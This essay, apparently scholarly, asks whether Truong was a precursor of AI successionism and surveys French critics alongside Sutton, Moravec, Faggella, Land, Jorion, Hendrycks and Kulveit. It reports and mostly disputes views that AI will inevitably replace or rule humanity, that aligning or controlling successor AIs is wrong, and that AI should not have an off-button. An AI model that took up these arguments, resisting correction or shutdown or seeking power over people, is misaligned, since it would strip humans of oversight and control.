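The philosopher Éric Sadin worries about what happens when machines are good enough to use. His *Le désert de nous-mêmes* ("The Desert of Ourselves"), published in 2025, is one of many books on AI. A search for "artificial intelligence" on a bookshop's website returned 750 titles (*L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, À contretemps). Sadin told Libération (2025) that chatbots produce a "language of death" that will surround our daily habits, and he foresees hordes of people who have lost the power of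 speech. He also describes a "linguistic capitalism" in which systems study how we express ourselves and choose words that will move us, mainly to get us to buy things.

The commercial claim is easier to test, because researchers can measure whether a chatbot's wording changes what people buy. The hordes are a prophecy, as sombre as anything in Truong. Truong could accept nearly all of it. If people hand over writing, learning and judgement because it is convenient, a succession could be well under way with everyone still alive. Sadin's disagreement with him would then be about whether to mourn that succession, and better chatbots would make the disagreement more urgent.

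### The charge of myth

The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia calls the singularity a myth in the title of his book *Le Mythe de la singularité* (2017). He criticizes, among other things, the habit of extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A century at that pace would bring fifty doublings and multiply the number by about a thousand million million. Past doublings don't guarantee future ones, and a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. Alombert (2025), in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, also calls the singularity a mythology. She thinks the phrase "artificial intelligence" is itself a symptom, since we now credit all kinds of devices with mental abilities when we talk of smart cities and machine learning.

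Other critics look for the myth's religious origins. Besnier compares transhumanists to the Gnostics of the first Christian centuries, who held that a clumsy or malicious creator had botched the world and that knowledge would prepare the way for its repair. Lecourt, in Lambert's summary, traces both the prophets of technology and the prophets of catastrophe to a single religious source, which gave technology the mission of saving humanity. He places the enthusiasts in the United States and the worriers in Europe, led by German philosophers. Truong does not fit neatly into this division, since he is a Frenchman who predicts a catastrophe and hopes some good will come of it, but he is a good example of the common source Lecourt describes.

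A belief with religious origins can still be true, so none of this refutes the Successor thesis. Ganascia's point about Moore's law is a stronger objection, though it applies less to Truong's definition, which sets no date. But a prediction with no deadline can't be proved wrong on any particular day, and this is one of the things people mean when they call a belief a myth.

Guillaume Fauvel, in a 2025 article, treats transhumanism as a fiction that shapes what people believe. Besnier fears that posthumanism has a future, at least as a guiding idea for innovation. His examples are Calico, the company Google set up to work against ageing, and Elon Musk's Neuralink, which develops links between brains and machines. These examples show that such ideas attract money, but not that the ideas will come true. Both companies also work on people's brains and bodies, not on a replacement for people.

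Besnier has acknowledged a weakness in this kind of criticism. When he first questioned the metaphysical ambitions of AI, some specialists told him they had no idea what he was talking about, because they were only tinkering with machines to make work and daily life easier. If their response is typical, the myth might matter more to philosophers who study AI than to the people who build it.

### Political refusal

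Pièces et main d'œuvre answers the tinkerers in a text on transhumanism, which it calls merely the name of the "smoky ideology" that rises from converging technologies. The group says researchers and engineers work towards the posthuman every day in the name of science, growth and jobs, and needn't believe in it or have heard of it. Truong could have written much the same, since a process driven by competition doesn't need believers either. But the two disagree about what to do, because if the posthuman depends on salaries and research programmes, the people paying for it could stop.

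Besnier reports Alexandre's warning that we must either board the AI train or stay on the platform as the "chimpanzees of the future". Pièces et main d'œuvre took up this insult as a name for people who refuse to board, in a pamphlet about three days among transhumanists. The pamphlet's narrator, a "melancholy cyborg" looking back on our time, says the main conflict of that time was between humans "of animal origin" and inhumans with a machine future. The rebels agreed on neither means nor ends, and the narrator, though sympathetic to them, doesn't know whether the last humans could have stopped the machine.

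Truong's obvious reply is that, because of competition, refusal in Grenoble or Paris only moves the work elsewhere. But that concerns only whether resistance would succeed, and people can be right to resist even if they lose.

The critics are also divided. Besnier rejected Ganascia's view that French literary theory and American theories of hypertext have little in common, and Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Le Jean-Gabriel illustré* is a mock-chivalric satire with Ganascia as its hero. Critics can object from different premises. Pièces et main d'œuvre, whose members call themselves secular freethinkers, says it is happy to meet religious opponents of the "machine-world".

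The same quarrel has now reached the social sciences. In June 2025 the sociologist Franck Cochoy published an article "for anti-Luddism", which objected to the refusal to credit AI with an intelligence like ours. In *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*, Bonanni (2025) answered with an open letter, accusing social scientists in its subtitle of doing AI's marketing. Whether AI has such an intelligence is partly a question of fact, and Cochoy may well be right about it. Bonanni could accept that and still object to a society that treats its members as machines.

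## Truong compared with other advocates of AI succession

Calling Truong a precursor of AI successionism could mean that he came first, that his position resembles the later ones, or that later writers got the idea from him. The first two can be true without the third. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, for example, and the botanists who announced much the same results in 1900 said they had reached them independently.

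### Who came first

In June 1863 the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer. Butler asked what sort of creature would follow humans as ruler of the Earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Truong's essay, published 138 years later, uses the same word for humanity's heir.

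Butler later addressed the objection that machines can't breed. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional scholar argues that machines reproduce with the help of people, just as red clover reproduces with the help of bumblebees, and nobody concludes from clover's need for bees that it has no reproductive system.

Butler did not welcome the machines, though. His letter ends by calling for war to the death against them, and the people of Erewhon have destroyed most of theirs. He may have been joking in both works.

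Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has a better claim than Truong to be the first successionist. Webb Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, quotes him announcing "This is the end" in 1987 and looking forward to machines we could be proud to have as descendants. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his line that our genes, after a four-billion-year arms race with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves". Moravec published his book *Mind Children* in 1988.

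Moravec borrowed part of his argument from the Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that life began as clay crystals that copied their own flaws as they grew. In his account, organic molecules first aided the crystals and later replaced them. Moravec thought machines would replace DNA in the same way. If Truong knew this hypothesis, the stone in his novel's title may also refer to the origin of life.

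Two more writers published before Truong's 1999 novel. The British philosopher Nick Land wrote in 1994 that nothing human would make it out of the near future. The historian George Dyson came very close to Truong's thesis in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), where he argued that intelligence was evolving across the worldwide computer network. He said he was on the side of nature but added that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines".

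The subject wasn't new in French either. The philosopher Jean-François Lyotard opened *L'Inhumain* (1988) with an essay on whether thought could go on without a body after the sun dies. One of its two speakers thinks technology is already preparing for this, and the other doubts that anything without a suffering, sexed body could really think.

Each of the main ideas seems to be older than Truong's books, though he may have been the first to combine them in a full-length book in French.

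### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward, and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In 2023 he gave a talk called "AI Succession". According to Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, he expected machines to succeed us as the main force behind progress and thought that, with care, humans could have a "comfortable retirement". Human retirees can defend their pensions in court and by voting, but it is unclear what would oblige machines to keep supporting us. Sutton's approval does not seem to depend on this retirement, since Truthdig quotes him as accepting that machines may "displace us from existence" and still telling us not to resist.

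He set out his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton regards all four steps as certain. If they were independent and each 90% likely, the chance of all four would be about 66%, so succession can be called "inevitable" only if every step is nearly certain.

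The first and last steps look weakest. The world had no government in 1987 either, yet every member of the United Nations has since ratified that year's Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Giving up a refrigerant is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence, but the treaty shows that countries can bind themselves without a world government. As for the last step, humans do control the fate of chimpanzees, but the cleverest humans rarely hold the most power, and engineers might be able to build an AI that doesn't seek power.

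Sutton also campaigns for the lack of central authority that his first step presents as a fact. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, covered in NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control" and urged his audience to resist them. By his own account, a central authority is one of the few things that could stop succession.

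Sutton's conclusion is broader than Truong's because it covers succession either to AI or to humans augmented by AI. The two men differ most over replicators. Truong's argument, as reconstructed, relies heavily on selection among things that copy themselves, whereas Sutton thinks the age of replicators is ending. He told Patel that parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, but designers understand what they make and can change it at will. He counts the arrival of designed beings as one of the four great stages of the universe.

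Current AI fits this picture badly. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that make up a neural network, and researchers are still trying to find out how the result works. By Sutton's own test, making such a network is closer to having a child than to designing a machine. Selection also continues after design begins, since companies copy the designs that sell and drop the others.

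Sutton said it is up to us whether we see AIs as our offspring, and take pride in them, or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship alone is little reassurance, since the Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have never controlled who has the atom bomb, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian who was tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change was being proposed.

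Sutton later agreed that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because an inevitable process happens whether or not people consent to it.

### Faggella and the worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, supports AI succession only if the successor has certain qualities. In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, the two main requirements are that it be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. He also hosts The Trajectory, a podcast with a series on the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes Faggella as believing that we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside.

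Such a standard also gives Faggella reason to oppose some successors, such as an unconscious system that covered the galaxy in factories. His January 2026 conversation with the writer Robert Wright, *AI After Us*, included a segment on succession scenarios to avoid.

Truong also requires consciousness, but only as part of his definition of "Successor", not as a goal for engineers. The astronomer Martin Rees, who sees humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, comes closer to Faggella. Their interview is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Consciousness would be very hard to apply as a condition without a test for it.

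Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, rejected AI succession at a "Worthy Successor" symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, apparently in September 2025. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with his outburst: "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" A successionist could reply that a conscious tool is a slave. That reply has some merit, but it would only give Carson a reason to oppose building conscious machines.

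### Land and Jorion

Land thinks capitalism drives succession. According to Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), a critical article about an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, Land believes that capitalism is creating an artificial superintelligence and will extinguish the human species in the process, and that all we can contribute is to get out of the way. Lê says Land finds this joyous because he is committed to an absolute, inhuman knowledge of reality rather than to the betterment of humanity.

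Land is probably closest to Truong in tone, as Truong also places hope in something "totally inhuman". But Truong's Successor at least inherits consciousness from us, whereas Land, in Lê's account, has no interest in preserving anything human.

Paul Jorion's position is much milder. In *Posthumanism, transhumanism, superhumanism and metahumanism from an adaptive standpoint*, he sorts the possible responses to human extinction into six groups, from denial to colonising space. Machine heirs belong to the group that accepts extinction. They would suit a ruined planet because they wouldn't need oxygen or drinkable water. But Jorion judges the responses by whether they help our species survive, and he says accepting extinction fails that test.

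One passage in his chapter does resemble Truong's argument. Jorion borrows Hegel's "cunning of Reason", the idea that humanity can take a decisive turn without anyone understanding what is happening. He suggests that the quest for immortality may unconsciously be preparing us to leave Earth, because once the planet is unliveable the alternatives will be other planets or "machine-successors to us". Like the competition Truong describes, this process needs nobody in charge, but in Jorion's version it might save us.

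| | What succeeds us | What drives it | Can people stop it? | Must it be conscious? | Is it good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong | A worldwide artificial form of life | Selection and competition (reconstructed) | Probably not | Yes | Unclear, but he speaks of hope |
| Sutton | AI or augmented humans | Research, with no world authority | No | Not stated | Yes, though it could go badly |
| Faggella | A worthy posthuman intelligence | Human choice, as a moral duty | Unworthy versions, ideally | Yes | Only if worthy |
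| Land | A superintelligence | Capitalism | No | Not stated | Yes, but not for humans |
| Jorion | Self-replicating intelligent machines | A ruined environment | Perhaps | Self-aware | Not for the survival of our species |

The last column matters most for deciding whether Truong was a successionist. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a Vox passage that defines successionists as people who consider AI our rightful heir. According to Vox, they believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so they think it wrong to keep the machines down or even to align them with human values. Truong's disgust at human "abominations" would fit that belief, but it is not evidence that machines will behave better, and he is not known to have said that controlling the Successor would be wrong.

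### The same evolution as a warning

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, opposes succession, but his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is the closest match to the predictive part of Truong's argument. He applies Lewontin's conditions for selection to AI systems competing for use by companies and armies. Suppose one firm has a manager approve every decision its AI makes and a rival does not. The rival is faster and cheaper, so its way of working spreads, and so do AIs that are good at acquiring influence. Hendrycks concludes that people should shape the motives of AI systems, limit what those systems can do and build institutions that reward cooperation.

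Truong's arguments resemble those of AI safety research as much as those of successionism, so similarity alone is not enough to make him a precursor of either.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit uses evolution to explain the belief in AI succession. He argues that thinking about AI's progress and its dangers is painful, and that ideologies will evolve to relieve the pain. Believing that humanity's replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable does this well, because the believer no longer has anything to dread. One reader of the post wrote slogans such as "AI Might doesn't make AI Right" to compete with successionist ideas.

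Kulveit's account might partly explain why so few people took up Truong's essay. In 2001 hardly anyone outside the field worried about AI, so the idea of a Successor had little distress to relieve. This is only a guess, because a difficult French essay can fail to find readers for many reasons. The account also doesn't refute successionism, since a similar account could explain why warnings of doom spread.

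Successionists have a stronger reply to their critics than that. People asked why human beings matter will probably name a property, such as consciousness, love or creativity, that a machine could in principle have more of. In an interview with the author David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", which is hard to dispute.

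The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. Parents wouldn't trade their daughter for a cleverer girl, and their refusal doesn't imply that they think her DNA is sacred. Cohen didn't think this reason always prevails, so a successionist can still argue that a vastly better future outweighs our attachment to existing people. But they then have to defend that trade, and pointing out that humans aren't unique doesn't justify it.

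Sutton also told Price that AIs are like children, and asked whether any parent would want a button for turning off a child who misbehaved. Surely none would, but rejecting the button still allows many other kinds of control. Parents don't let young children drive, and courts can imprison those children if they commit crimes as adults.

### Successor, extension or ruler

Successionists became more visible in 2026. In February, Sutton (2026) again called AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development in *The future of AI*, and said we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". On 5 October, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment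 War?* that many people took Musk to be endorsing the replacement of our species. But his post doesn't quite imply this, because a bootloader normally stays on the machine after it has done its job.

Torres thinks the term "AI successionism" makes the problem look smaller than it is. In Torres's view, most believers in the dominant Silicon Valley outlook also want posthumans to replace our biological species, but they want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Webb Wright describes a possible example in which the investor Peter Thiel was asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated, said yes, and then talked about changing "your whole body".

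Torres has a point. The two projects could end in much the same way for someone who wants to stay biological, even though only one is meant to benefit people alive now.

Others expect humanity to survive without being in charge. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to permanent rule by an AI that would hopefully be benevolent. He would have preferred another outcome, but thought this one much better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover. Williams reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just denied that he or his company supports one, but argues that Amodei's writing suggests otherwise.

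A handover of control is not a succession in Truong's sense, since people would go on living and having experiences. But it could easily lead to one, because they could no longer prevent their own replacement.

### Whether anyone got it from Truong

Sutton, Faggella, Land, Jorion, Hendrycks and Kulveit do not appear to cite Truong. Land and Moravec had stated their views before 1999, so they can't have got them from his books. Sutton, Faggella, Hendrycks and Kulveit write in English, and *Totalement inhumaine* doesn't seem to have been translated into English.

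Jorion is the most likely exception. He writes in French as well as English and worked on artificial intelligence in the late 1980s. But none of the seven works in his chapter's reference list is by Truong, though he could have read Truong without citing him.

Similarity alone can't make up for the missing evidence of influence. Editors of old manuscripts know that two copies can agree on the correct wording for many reasons, but if both contain the same strange mistake, one scribe probably copied the other or both copied the same source. The word "Successor" isn't a useful clue because Butler had already used it. A later writer's description of the machines as a new cabin for consciousness, or use of *the Successor* as a proper name, would be a much better clue.

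Moravec may well have influenced Truong. As a specialist in artificial intelligence writing about machine heirs in the late 1990s, Truong could easily have read him. Any notes in *Totalement inhumaine* would be the first place to check.
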